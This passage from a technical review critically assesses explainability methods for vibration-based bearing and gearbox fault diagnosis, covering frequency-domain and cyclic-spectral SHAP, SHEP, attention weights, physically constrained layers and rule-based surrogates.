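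Some earlier fault-diagnosis studies computed the scores over time and then took the spectrum of the score curve. That spectrum shows how fast the scores fluctuate, which is different from how much each frequency contributed. For example, a linear network might detect a 100 Hz wave by multiplying the signal by a matching 100 Hz pattern. Each reading's score is then the product of two 100 Hz waves, which oscillates at 200 Hz. The spectrum of the scores would peak at 200 Hz, where the signal has no energy.

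### Putting a transform in front of the model

A sounder approach keeps the network f unchanged and puts an inverse transform in front of it. Let T be a transform that turns a signal into, say, its spectrum, and let T⁻¹ be its inverse. Applying T and then T⁻¹ returns the original signal, so f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x))). The inverse transform and the network together form a new model that takes a spectrum as input and gives the same diagnosis as before, without retraining.

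For SHAP, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Transform the recording and set aside whatever the inverse will need, usually the phase (where each wave is in its cycle).
2. Replace some of the components with those of a background recording.
3. Convert the altered spectrum back into an ordinary signal.
4. Run the unchanged network on that signal and note the fault score.

Repeating this for many groups of components gives each frequency a Shapley value. Some of the altered signals will be unlike anything a machine could produce, which is also a weakness of SHAP when it is applied to tables of features.

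Relevance propagation needs only one extra step to assign relevance to frequencies, which Vielhaben and colleagues call a virtual inspection layer. Each reading x_n is a sum of waves, and frequency k receives a share of the reading's relevance R_n in proportion to the part s_kn it contributes: R_k = Σ_n (s_kn / x_n) R_n. Because the parts add up to the reading, the total relevance stays the same. Kechris and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to transforms that produce complex numbers, such as the Fourier transform. Their version also allows more sensible baselines, such as the same recording with one component filtered out.

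Relevance scores over frequency can expose a flaw in a model that scores over time would not reveal. Vielhaben and colleagues added low-frequency noise to recordings of the spoken digit zero and left the other digits clean. A network trained on this data labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit, because it had learned to rely on the noise. Its relevance over time looked much like that of a properly trained network, apart from some weight on the silences before and after the word. Its relevance over frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. A vibration network that relied on the background hum of one test rig could be just as hard to detect from scores over time.

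### Carrier and modulation in four domains

The transform determines which part of a fault's pattern the scores can pick out. According to the CS-SHAP paper, Herwig and Borghesani extended SHAP to the frequency and time-frequency domains in 2023. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, who also scored explanations against expert reasoning, extended it to the envelope spectrum the same year. Chen and colleagues argue that each of these domains shows only part of a fault.

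| Domain | Carrier frequency | Modulation frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Shown directly | Only as the spacing of sidebands | Noise hides the sidebands |
| Time-frequency | Shown coarsely | Only as the timing of impacts | Impact times vary |
| Envelope | Not shown | Shown with its multiples | Merges carriers that share an impact rate |
| Cyclic-spectral | Shown | Shown with its multiples | Many scores to compute |

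Time-frequency maps are also less accurate when short windows blur neighbouring frequencies. In a four-frequency test by Vielhaben and colleagues, only 36% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies when each window covered a tenth of the signal, compared with 80% when each covered half.

The cyclic-spectral domain puts the carrier frequency on one axis and the modulation frequency on the other. To compute it, Chen and colleagues take a spectrogram's energy at each frequency f and time t and apply a Fourier transform along the time axis:

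CS(f, α) = ∫ |STFT(f, t)|² e^(−i2παt) dt,

where STFT is the short-time Fourier transform behind the spectrogram and α is the modulation frequency. If a damaged outer race makes the housing ring at 3.4 kHz, the energy at 3.4 kHz rises and falls 107.5 times a second, and the map has a spot where 3.4 kHz meets 107.5 Hz. A steady tone has constant energy, so it appears at α = 0.

The inverse recovers a signal by undoing the second Fourier transform, taking the square root of the energy, restoring the saved phase and inverting the spectrogram. CS-SHAP uses this inverse to compute Shapley values for the cells of the map. When SHAP replaces some cells with those from another recording, the reconstructed energy can be negative at some moments, and the published formulas include no rule for taking its square root.

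### CS-SHAP on simulated and real faults

Chen and colleagues first tested CS-SHAP on simulated signals for which they knew the correct explanation. Each signal contained two trains of decaying impacts, plus noise of equal power.

| Component | Carrier frequency | Modulation frequency | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz | All three classes |
| Healthy | Random, 1–4 kHz | Random, 20–200 Hz | Healthy only |
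| Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz | Fault 1 only |
| Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz | Fault 2 only |

The researchers generated 5,000 signals per class, trained a convolutional network on 70% of them and tested it on the rest, where it reached 99.98% accuracy. A good explanation should give no credit to the shared component, which can't distinguish the classes. It should also attribute a healthy prediction largely to the absence of the two fault components, since the healthy component is different every time.

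CS-SHAP met both expectations, and it gave the healthy component a small positive score. Grad-CAM gave only a coarse picture. Time-domain SHAP gave certain impacts high scores but showed nothing more. The frequency, time-frequency and envelope versions of SHAP all did well, each on its own axis. The simulation is therefore good evidence for moving out of the time domain, but weak evidence for the cyclic-spectral domain in particular, because the shared component and the two fault components all differ in both carrier and modulation frequency, and either axis is enough to separate them.

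The case for using both axes comes from the real recordings. In the paper's pairs of numbers, the first is the impact rate (the modulation) and the second is the resonance (the carrier), although the text labels them the other way round. With the labels corrected, the inner-race fault has carriers at 2.74 and 3.54 kHz, both modulated at 162.45 Hz, and a steady tone at 1.46 kHz. The outer-race fault has carriers at 2.87 and 3.4 kHz, both modulated at 107.55 Hz. The ball fault has a carrier near 3.3 kHz.

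The CWRU test used four classes (healthy and the three fault types at the smallest size), with 119 samples each. The network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers split the samples at random, so here too the network may have recognised individual bearings.

In two of the other domains, SHAP gave ambiguous results when components overlapped in frequency. The inner-race carrier at 3.54 kHz is close to the ball fault's carrier at 3.3 kHz, and frequency-domain SHAP gave both positive and negative scores around 3.3 kHz for the same diagnosis. CS-SHAP separated the two carriers by their modulation. In the envelope domain, SHAP gave 107.55 Hz a high score for the outer-race fault but couldn't show which of two carriers it belonged to. CS-SHAP and the time-frequency version of SHAP both scored the 3.4 kHz carrier higher.

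The mixed scores may be faithful but hard to read, because a narrow band can contain some energy that favours an inner-race label and some that favours a ball fault. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in calling them incorrect. The envelope result is similarly incomplete, although a technician who only wants to know which race is damaged needs the modulation frequency, not the carrier.

The most interesting CWRU result is that CS-SHAP attributed much of the healthy motor's classification to a steady line at 360 Hz, along with the absence of some fault components. Chen and colleagues treat the line as a legitimate sign of health. But it doesn't match this bearing's ball count, and 360 Hz is six times the 60 Hz US mains frequency, so the line may well be electrical. If so, the explanation has revealed a feature of one recording session that has little to do with the bearing's health.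 They could easily have checked how far the classification depends on the line by removing it and running the network again.

The third dataset came from a private helical gearbox with a healthy state, wear, pitting and a cracked tooth. It had 76 samples per class, and the network again reached 100% accuracy. Gear faults are harder to explain because they share more frequencies. For the cracked tooth, carriers at 1.1 and 2.1 kHz were both modulated at 7.683 Hz, the rotation rate of the driven gear. SHAP in the envelope domain highlighted that rate but not the carriers. In the frequency domain, it assigned almost no importance to either carrier, while the time-frequency and cyclic-spectral versions assigned more importance to the 2.1 kHz carrier than to the 1.1 kHz one.

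For wear and pitting, the paper reports that SHAP in the frequency domain gave contradictory scores at 1,260 Hz, twice the tooth-meshing frequency, because both faults have a carrier there. CS-SHAP gave only positive scores for wear and only negative ones for pitting. However, the paper lists the pitting carrier at 630 Hz, with the same 7.683 Hz modulation as the wear component. If both carriers really were at 1,260 Hz, the two components would occupy the same spot on the cyclic-spectral map, and CS-SHAP couldn't separate them either. At least one of the entries must be wrong, so it is unclear what this example demonstrates.

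The samples were also short for such a slow modulation. At the stated 12,000 readings a second, a sample of 2,000 readings covers only 1.3 turns of the driven gear. The same group's later SHEP paper gives a rate of 5,000 readings a second for what appears to be the same dataset, and at that rate a sample would cover 3.1 turns.

All of these comparisons between domains rest on visual inspection. For the two real datasets, Chen and colleagues identified each fault's components from plots of the signals, including the cyclic-spectral map, and then judged whether the highlighted regions matched. This favours CS-SHAP, because its scores appear on one of the maps used to identify those components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks objective reference answers and measures. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) likewise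 notes that attribution maps in general have no theoretical reference value, so an expert usually has to judge them by eye.

The problem is clearest where Chen and colleagues explain the same outer-race sample for other kinds of network. A simple network that gave the correct label a probability of 69% relied slightly on the 3.4 kHz component and hardly at all on the one at 2.87 kHz. A transformer, a network built around attention, gave the label 100% and relied mainly on the 3.4 kHz component, though its map also had some stray scores in empty areas. A deep convolutional network (ResNet) also gave the label 100% and used both components. The researchers regard the ResNet's map as the most reasonable because it matches the signal, and they suspect that the transformer's explanations are unstable. But the transformer may have ignored the weaker component, in which case its map is less plausible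 than the ResNet's but equally faithful.

Adding noise to an outer-race sample lowered the network's probability for the correct label from 100% to 80.22% when the noise was as powerful as the signal, and to 33.66% when it was ten times as powerful. The scores for the two carriers faded but remained visible.

### A cheaper approximation of SHAP

Computing Shapley values is slow even for a few dozen features, and a cyclic-spectral map can have thousands of cells. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, reduce the work in two ways. They merge neighbouring cells into patches that share a score, and they replace the full set of groups with two extreme cases:

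- Remove: take the recording, replace component i with background values, and measure how far the fault score falls.
- Add: take background recordings, insert component i from the recording, and measure how far the score rises.

The SHEP score is the average of the two changes, each of which captures something the other misses. In the simulated data, removing components from a fault 2 signal showed that fault 2's own frequencies mattered. Adding components to background signals showed that the absence of fault 1 frequencies also mattered, because inserting the fault 2 signal's quiet band into them erased the fault 1 component.

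With only two components, SHEP equals the exact Shapley value, because each component can only come first or last. With more, it skips the cases where a component comes between others, and its scores may not add up to the change in output. Suppose five harmonics of a fault frequency carry the same information, so any one of them raises the fault score by 0.4 and the rest add nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 0.08, for a total of 0.4. SHEP averages the effect of adding a harmonic on its own (0.4) and of removing it from the full set (0), so each scores 0.2 and the total is 1.0. Bearing faults produce families of harmonics and sidebands, so a group of related spectral lines could look more important than it is.

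Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same pattern, to measure how closely SHEP agreed with SHAP. With the smallest patches, most values exceeded 0.8 on both the CWRU and gearbox data, and larger patches generally increased the agreement. Two simpler methods that only mask or scale the components of the recording agreed less well with SHAP. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so it can't detect that SHEP's scores fail to add up. The SHAP scores were also estimates, computed from only five random orders of the components. The close agreement shows that SHEP approximates these estimates well, but not whether either method is faithful to the network.

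The table gives their measured times for one simulated sample, which represents a fifth of a second of vibration.

| Domain | SHEP, smallest patches | SHAP, smallest patches | SHEP, largest patches | SHAP, largest patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 11.55 s | 61.26 s | 0.38 s | 18.17 s |
| Envelope | 2.40 s | 23.40 s | 0.23 s | 18.53 s |
| Time-frequency | 162.48 s | 783.90 s | 3.64 s | 46.91 s |
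| Cyclic-spectral | 130.17 s | 656.88 s | 3.41 s | 50.62 s |

With the smallest patches, SHEP is about five times faster than SHAP in three domains and ten times faster in the envelope domain. A fivefold speedup is expected, since SHEP replaces five random orders with a single pair of cases. The gap looks far wider with the largest patches, partly because SHAP always took at least about 18 seconds, however few components it scored.

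The largest patches are too coarse for much diagnostic use. In the frequency domain, each covers 48 spectral lines, or about 240 Hz of the simulated signal, which is wider than the spacing between a fault's sidebands. Chen and colleagues could no longer tell the contribution of fault 2's presence from that of fault 1's absence.

The SHEP paper leaves gradient-based methods out of its comparison on the grounds that the transforms may disrupt the gradients. Vielhaben and colleagues had already computed integrated gradients through a Fourier transform in 2023, so the comparison was possible at least in the frequency domain. Integrated gradients also takes less computation. It needs 20 to 300 network calls, whereas SHEP with the smallest frequency patches needs about 10,000 altered signals, because it adds and removes each of 335 components against 15 background recordings.

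Chen and colleagues present SHEP as a step towards real-time explanations. It takes more than two minutes to produce a detailed cyclic-spectral map of a fifth of a second of signal, so it is better suited to examining a recording after an alarm than to running continuously.

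## Attention and networks with interpretable layers

SHAP and similar methods need extra computation after each diagnosis, which can take minutes for a detailed cyclic-spectral map. With some networks, researchers instead try to interpret parts of the model directly. The most common such part is attention, which computes weights over its input during each diagnosis. Other networks have a layer whose parameters are restricted to physical quantities, such as frequencies.

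### How attention assigns weights

Attention combines several pieces of input in proportions that depend on the input itself. The pieces may be segments of a vibration signal or readings from different sensors. The network turns each piece into a list of numbers h_i, gives it a score s_i, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The next layer receives the weighted sum Σ a_i h_i.

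Suppose three segments have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that each h_i is a single number measuring evidence of an outer-race fault. It is 0.9 for the first and third segments, which each contain an impact, and 0.4 for the second. The weighted sum is then 0.78.

A transformer gives each segment of the signal its own set of weights over all the segments. It computes these weights from a score for each pair of segments, q·k/√d, where q and k are lists of d numbers that the network derives from the first and second segment respectively. A signal cut into N segments therefore produces an N × N table of weights. Each layer computes several of these tables in parallel, one per head, so producing a single heat map requires choosing a layer and deciding how to combine the heads.

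### Reading the weights on machine signals

*Interpreting network knowledge with attention mechanism* (2020), an early bearing study, added attention to a recurrent network, plotted the weights over segments of the signal, and concluded that the network could locate the informative parts. *A novel time-frequency Transformer based on self-attention mechanism* (2021) plotted the weights over time in the first and last attention layers of a bearing network. The weights were almost the same for every fault in the first layer but differed by fault type in later layers, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had found each fault's key features. However, by the last layer, each position mixes information from the whole recording, so a large weight there doesn't show that the matching moment in the signal mattered.

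Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *FE-MCFormer*, tested a transformer-like network on noisy data from 18 Paderborn bearings, six of them healthy and the rest artificially damaged. Accuracy was 99.1% when the noise was 1.6 times as powerful as the signal and 73.0% when it was ten times as powerful. Each bearing was its own class, including each healthy one, so these figures measure how well the network recognised individual bearings.

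The researchers plotted attention in the network's fourth block for two outer-race faults and one inner-race fault, and circled the places where high weights coincided with impacts. The map is fine enough to locate individual impacts, since each position covers about half a millisecond and the outer-race impacts come 13 milliseconds apart. But the block multiplies its internal signal by the weights and then adds the unweighted signal back. The signal at a position with zero weight therefore still reaches the later layers, so the map doesn't show how much each position contributed.

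Some papers draw much stronger conclusions from the weights. In *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026), the average weight linking stored expert knowledge to signal segments ranged only from 0.106 to 0.118. The paper still cites its weights as part of the proof that the network has learned "genuine bearing dynamics expertise rather than statistical co-occurrence", although a network that had learned only correlations could produce the same numbers.

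Attention weights over sensors show, at best, which inputs the model relied on, and these can easily include a sensor far from the failed part. *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism* (2024) nevertheless presents the three most heavily weighted inputs for one fault as its causes.

### Whether the weights explain the output

The dispute over attention began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both conditions on recurrent networks that classified texts or answered questions about them.

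The attention weights mostly failed the first test. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlation, because its internal state at one word also carries information about the others.

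For the second test, they kept the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found were often almost as different from the originals as any weights could be. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the output was the same. The three-segment example above shows how this can happen, because swapping the weights of the first and third segments changes the heat map but leaves the sum at 0.78.

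Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but not the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to match a single output. The trained network might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

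The researchers instead trained whole new networks to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This still produced alternative weights, but less extreme ones. They then gave the weights to a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. On hospital records of diabetes, this model scored 0.753 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with equal weights. The alternative weights also did worse than the original ones on two of the other three datasets, and equally well on the third.

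*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises their method in turn, arguing that making the new network repeat the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards weights similar to the original's. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method failed to produce different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

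For a bearing, swapping weights between two impacts would be harmless, because either map would point the engineer to impacts. It would be much more serious if the weights could move to stretches without impacts and leave the diagnosis unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested this on a vibration network. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest check, replacing the learned weights with equal ones, would be easy to run. On two news datasets, it lowered the score by less than 0.01, so learning the weights made little difference there. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test by removing attention from their network. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.7 points, so attention improves the diagnosis somewhat, although this doesn't validate the individual maps.

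The nearest test on machine data involves predicting the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines rather than the type of fault. Researchers do treat attention as an explanation on this task. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) shows attention weights for five engines, all concentrated on the last five to ten of 30 time steps. Because the maps look much the same, a mechanic could learn little from them about any particular engine.

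In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) blanked out the 20% of inputs that each method ranked highest. The predicted remaining useful life (RUL) changed by 35.8 cycles with integrated gradients, 35.3 with occlusion (which blanks small patches in turn) and only 12.6 with attention. They concluded that attention is weakly faithful and should not be used to single out a sensor.

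The gap probably overstates attention's weakness. The attention weights came from a transformer and the other scores from a recurrent network, which may react more strongly to missing data. The attention map also ranked only time steps, so the test removed six whole steps, while the other methods could pick individual readings. A fairer test would compare all the methods on one network and include randomly chosen inputs for comparison. *CVTA* (2026) tested attention differently, by setting selected weights to zero, rescaling the rest and measuring the change in error. The weights passed this test, but on data with clinical variables.

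### Filters with physical meaning

An ordinary convolutional filter that spans 64 readings has 64 free weights, and its learned shape need not resemble anything an engineer would recognise. A constrained layer fixes the general shape and learns only a few parameters. For a band-pass filter, these are the lower and upper cut-off frequencies, f₁ and f₂:

g(t) = [sin(2πf₂t) − sin(2πf₁t)] / (πt).

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* describes WaveletKernelNet, a 2022 design whose first layer consists of wavelet filters. Each filter is a short waveform ψ that training can stretch by a factor a and shift by b, giving ψ((t − b)/a)/√a. Stretching the waveform lowers the frequency it responds to.

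After training, an engineer can list the frequency bands that the first layer passes. A band around 3.4 kHz, for example, would cover one of the resonances in the CWRU outer-race recording. But this resonance is only the carrier frequency. The later layers still have to extract the modulation frequency, which indicates the damaged part, and they are as opaque as in any other network. The bands are also the same for every recording, so they can't be used to explain why a particular bearing got its label.

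Yuan and colleagues use a looser constraint, with one learned weight W(f) for each frequency. Their first layer computes the signal's spectrum, multiplies it by these weights, converts the result back to a signal and adds a tenth of it to the original, so each frequency component is multiplied by 1 + 0.1W(f). The envelope spectra of the filtered signals had peaks near the computed fault frequencies (about 76 Hz for the outer race and 124 Hz for the inner race) and their multiples.

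This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a peak could fall near a multiple of 76 Hz by chance. A single input lasts 32 milliseconds, so its spectrum has only one line every 31 Hz. Bands of that width around every multiple of 76 Hz would cover two-fifths of the frequency axis.

### Unrolling a sparse-coding algorithm

Sparse coding describes a signal X as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. If the columns of a matrix D are the patterns and Z lists how much of each to use, the aim is to minimise

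½‖DZ − X‖² + α‖Z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values in Z, which pushes most of them to zero. A standard algorithm starts with Z = 0 and repeats the step

Z ← h_θ(W_e X + S Z), with W_e = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L,

where L is a constant that keeps the steps small enough. The function h_θ moves every value towards zero by θ = α/L and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. With θ = 0.5, the values 1.2, −0.3 and −0.9 become 0.7, 0 and −0.4.

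Unrolling turns a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a network, and training then adjusts the matrices and thresholds. The SHEP paper by Chen and colleagues cites diagnostic networks of this type that use the learned dictionaries to highlight fault features. One dictionary pattern might look like the decaying vibration after an impact, and Z would show where it occurs. This interpretation holds only while W_e and S still belong to the same dictionary. If training adjusts them separately, as the best-known version allows, the layers may no longer solve any sparse-coding problem. The classifier that turns Z into a fault label is usually an ordinary network.

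Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LISTA-Transformer Model Based on Sparse Coding and Attention Mechanism*, combine an unrolled sparse-coding network with an image transformer that runs alongside it and exchanges information with it. The input is a time-frequency image of the vibration signal. Accuracy on CWRU was 98.5%, which they report as 3.3% above traditional methods. They base their claim of interpretability partly on the algorithm's clear mathematics, but ordinary convolution is also mathematically clear, and the exchange with the transformer makes the sparse code harder to interpret on its own.

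### Whether readable layers cost accuracy

CWRU scores are too close to 100% to show whether interpretable layers reduce accuracy, but the networks' scores differ clearly under heavy noise. The table gives the accuracies Yuan and colleagues reported, in per cent.

| Noise power relative to signal | Full network | Without first-layer frequency weights | Without attention | Ordinary transformer | ResNet50 |
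|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| 2.5 times | 98.0 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 4 times | 94.7 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| 6.3 times | 86.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 58.2 | 72.9 |
| 10 times | 73.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 43.4 | 58.9 |

The second and third columns give the fairest comparison because they differ only in the frequency weights. Adding this readable layer raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.0 points. However, the layer can still learn almost any filter, so the result is weaker evidence about a layer restricted to a few wavelets. The noise was also artificial and equally strong at all frequencies, whereas factory noise also includes hum and impacts from other machines.

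Physical constraints should help most when labelled faults are scarce, because a filter with two parameters needs less data than one with 64. Yuan and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this because it used 800 training samples per bearing. Researchers could test it by training the same network with and without the constraint on smaller and smaller datasets, then evaluating it on new bearings.

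### Outputs that can be checked against bearing physics

Another approach makes the network output a quantity that an engineer can check, without changing its layers. DENet, the system in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, outputs a fault label, a predicted fault frequency and the location of impacts in the signal. The engineer can compare the predicted frequency with the one computed from the bearing's geometry and speed.

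A network trained at only one shaft speed could memorise one frequency per label. To prevent this, the researchers stretched or compressed half of the training signals in time and adjusted their target frequencies to match. On Paderborn data, the average error was 1.3 Hz for outer-race faults and 12.4 Hz for inner-race faults. On another dataset with three shaft speeds, the overall error was 6.1 Hz, compared with 9.4 Hz for always guessing the best single frequency for each fault type.

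Adding the extra outputs changed accuracy by between −0.17 and +0.16 percentage points across four kinds of network, with no statistically significant loss. But these outputs are separate from the classifier and don't restrict it, so the result is little evidence of how interpretable layers affect accuracy. The separation also means that the classifier doesn't base its label on them. When the researchers fed random numbers to the part that predicts the frequency, classification accuracy was still 98.35%, compared with 98.68% for the full system.

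The network also doesn't measure the frequency it predicts. Each Paderborn input lasts 16 milliseconds, enough for only 1.2 outer-race impacts, so the network can't be timing the gaps between them. The researchers presume that it uses other features, such as how fast the ringing fades. The impact locations are even weaker evidence, because the network learned them from an automatic peak finder that also marks bursts in healthy bearings.

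The frequency can still help catch mistakes. On the Paderborn data, 0.03% of diagnoses were wrong when the frequency was within 5 Hz of the value computed for the predicted fault, and 15.3% were wrong when it was more than 20 Hz away. The classifier's own confidence was a slightly better warning sign overall, and a much better one on the data with several speeds. The frequency added useful information mainly where confidence exceeded 99%. In that group, 7 of 905 diagnoses with a deviation above 10 Hz were wrong, compared with 7 of 15,960 with a smaller deviation. A plant could send the high-confidence diagnoses that deviate by more than 10 Hz to an expert.

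These error rates may not hold on new machines, because neighbouring segments shared half their readings and the researchers balanced the split by fault class, not by bearing. The frequency check also misses the most dangerous mistakes, which are faulty segments labelled as healthy, because it covers only segments that the network labels as faulty. The network made this mistake on 182 of 18,018 faulty Paderborn segments. Extending the check to segments labelled as healthy would probably not help, because the predicted frequency for the mislabelled segments also tends towards the value for a healthy bearing. An ordinary envelope spectrum isn't affected by the network's errors, and over a full four-second Paderborn recording it can separate frequencies 0.25 Hz apart.

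## Rules, decision trees and similar past cases

Rules explain a diagnosis by listing conditions that a technician can check, whereas heat maps and attention weights highlight parts of a signal without showing what about them led to the diagnosis. A system can also show the technician a similar past case.

### From a tree path to a rule

A decision tree sorts recordings with a series of yes-or-no tests. For the CWRU bearing at 30 turns per second, a small tree might test whether the envelope spectrum's peak at 107.5 Hz is more than five times the background level, and then whether the peak at 215 Hz is more than three times that level. If both answers are yes, the path ends at the label "outer-race fault". The path is equivalent to a rule:

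IF the 107.5 Hz peak exceeds 5 × background AND the 215 Hz peak exceeds 3 × background, THEN outer-race fault.

A technician can measure both peaks and see how far each is from its threshold.

A rule's coverage is the share of recordings that meet its conditions, and its accuracy is the share of those recordings that it labels correctly. If 80 of 1,000 recordings meet both conditions and 76 of the 80 come from bearings with outer-race damage, the rule's coverage is 8% and its accuracy is 95%.

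Researchers can train a decision tree or an ordered list of rules directly on labelled recordings. They can also fit one to the outputs of a black-box model, which makes it a surrogate. Researchers usually measure a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of recordings on which it gives the same label as the black box, whether or not that label is right. Another option is to build a network out of fuzzy rules, whose conditions a reading can partly meet.

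### Rules taken directly from the data

*Development of Rule-Based Diagnostic Automation Technology for Elevator Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses five decision trees with vibration thresholds. In one example, an elevator's hoisting machine turned 1.12 times a second. Vibration at that rate was 1.42 gal (1 gal is 1 cm/s²), too weak to count as the dominant component, but vibration at two to four times the rate totaled more than 2.5 gal. These results lead to a diagnosis of misalignment, and a mechanic can check each step. The researchers compared the system with their own analysis of ten recordings from one site, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

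A rule can be easy to check and still have little to do with the fault. *Biomimicry as a decision-making methodology in condition monitoring* (2025) sorts CWRU recordings with four rules:

1. If the peak value is below 1 and the strongest frequency lies between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz, the bearing is healthy.
2. If the peak value is below 1 and the strongest frequency lies elsewhere, a ball is damaged.
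3. If the peak value is above 1 and the strongest frequency lies between 2,500 and 3,000 Hz, the inner race is damaged.
4. In all other cases, the outer race is damaged.

These rules labelled 98.5% of 480 segments correctly. However, the researchers chose the thresholds from plots of the same dataset, which covered one load and one fault size. The rules also use carrier frequencies rather than fault frequencies, so they could fail on another machine with the same bearing. The last rule is the riskiest because it labels any strong vibration outside the 2,500–3,000 Hz band as "outer race", including vibration from a loose bolt.

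Rules that experts write from their own knowledge tend to have gaps. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning-Enhanced Belief Rule Base for Sensor-Based Bearing Health Condition Assessment* that such a rule base can't diagnose a fault type for which nobody wrote a rule, even if the training data contain examples of it. Their system searches the data for candidate rules to fill the gaps.

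### Surrogates and the cases they miss

A surrogate can approximate a model's behaviour as a whole or only near one reading. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic*, use a local surrogate that works like LIME but with a fuzzy tree instead of a linear model. They trained a neural network on simulated data for a frigate's gas turbine. To explain a reading, they find the most similar readings, use the network to label them and fit a small tree to those labels.

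The system identified compressor wear with 99.2% accuracy and turbine wear with 98.9%. A single ordinary decision tree, trained directly on the data, reached 96.8% and 91.8%. The explanations were short, with five rules for a healthy compressor and six for a worn one. One rule is that the compressor is degraded, with a confidence of 0.97, if its outlet temperature is medium and the gas generator's speed is high.

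The words "medium" and "high" are less helpful than a threshold, because the software redefines them for each neighbourhood. The healthy and degraded examples differed by only about 5 degrees and 54 rpm, at a speed of around 7,100 rpm. Two of the published rules for the healthy compressor have identical wording but different confidences, 0.77 and 0.56. The results include no overall figure for fidelity, which is how often the small trees agree with the network they are meant to explain.

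Rules extracted from a model's own parts can also disagree with the model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes inTrees, which collects paths from the trees of a random forest, removes redundant conditions and builds an ordered list of rules in which the first match gives the label. It selects rules for low error on the observed outcomes, with coverage and brevity as tie-breakers, so the list need not reproduce the forest's predictions.

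Even a high fidelity figure can be misleading when faults are rare. Suppose a network labels 945 of 1,000 recordings healthy and 55 faulty, and a surrogate agrees with it on 940 of the healthy ones and 10 of the faulty ones. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but it matches the network on only 18% of the faults. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work that avoids this problem by computing fidelity separately for each class. *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a fidelity to each leaf of a surrogate tree, so a technician could see how closely each rule matches the network.

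A surrogate's disagreements with the network are also likely to fall on the hardest cases. If a network beats a simple tree only on the most difficult 3% of recordings, a surrogate can disagree with the network on all of these and still have 97% fidelity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar effect in models that predict numbers. High-fidelity surrogates did not reproduce the networks' advantage over simple models, and several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

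*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a 2020 result that any random forest can be turned into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. However, that tree may be far too large to read.

### Fuzzy rules inside a network

With an ordinary threshold, a tiny change in a reading can flip the diagnosis. Fuzzy rules avoid this by letting a reading belong partly to several categories. Suppose a signal's energy is 0.8 "high" and 0.2 "medium", and its impact level is 0.5 of each. The rule for high energy and high impact then fires with strength 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If rule r fires with strength w_r and has the conclusion β_r, the output is the weighted average

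y = Σ_r w_r β_r / Σ_r w_r.

Four rules cover the combinations here. If their damage scores are 1 for high–high, 0.6 for the two mixed combinations and 0.2 for medium–medium, the output is 0.72. This output combines scores from more than one rule, so quoting only the strongest rule leaves out part of the reasoning.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. With three categories per input, six inputs need 729 rules and 13 need about 1.6 million. One remedy is to arrange the rules in levels, with each group of inputs feeding an intermediate result. *A Correlation-Decoupled Interval Belief Rule Base for Interpretable Cross-Condition Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Yan, Yu and Li, 2026) instead builds rules for one feature at a time, so each new feature adds to the number of rules instead of multiplying it. It also transforms the features to make them less correlated, because rules for correlated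 features may count the same evidence more than once.

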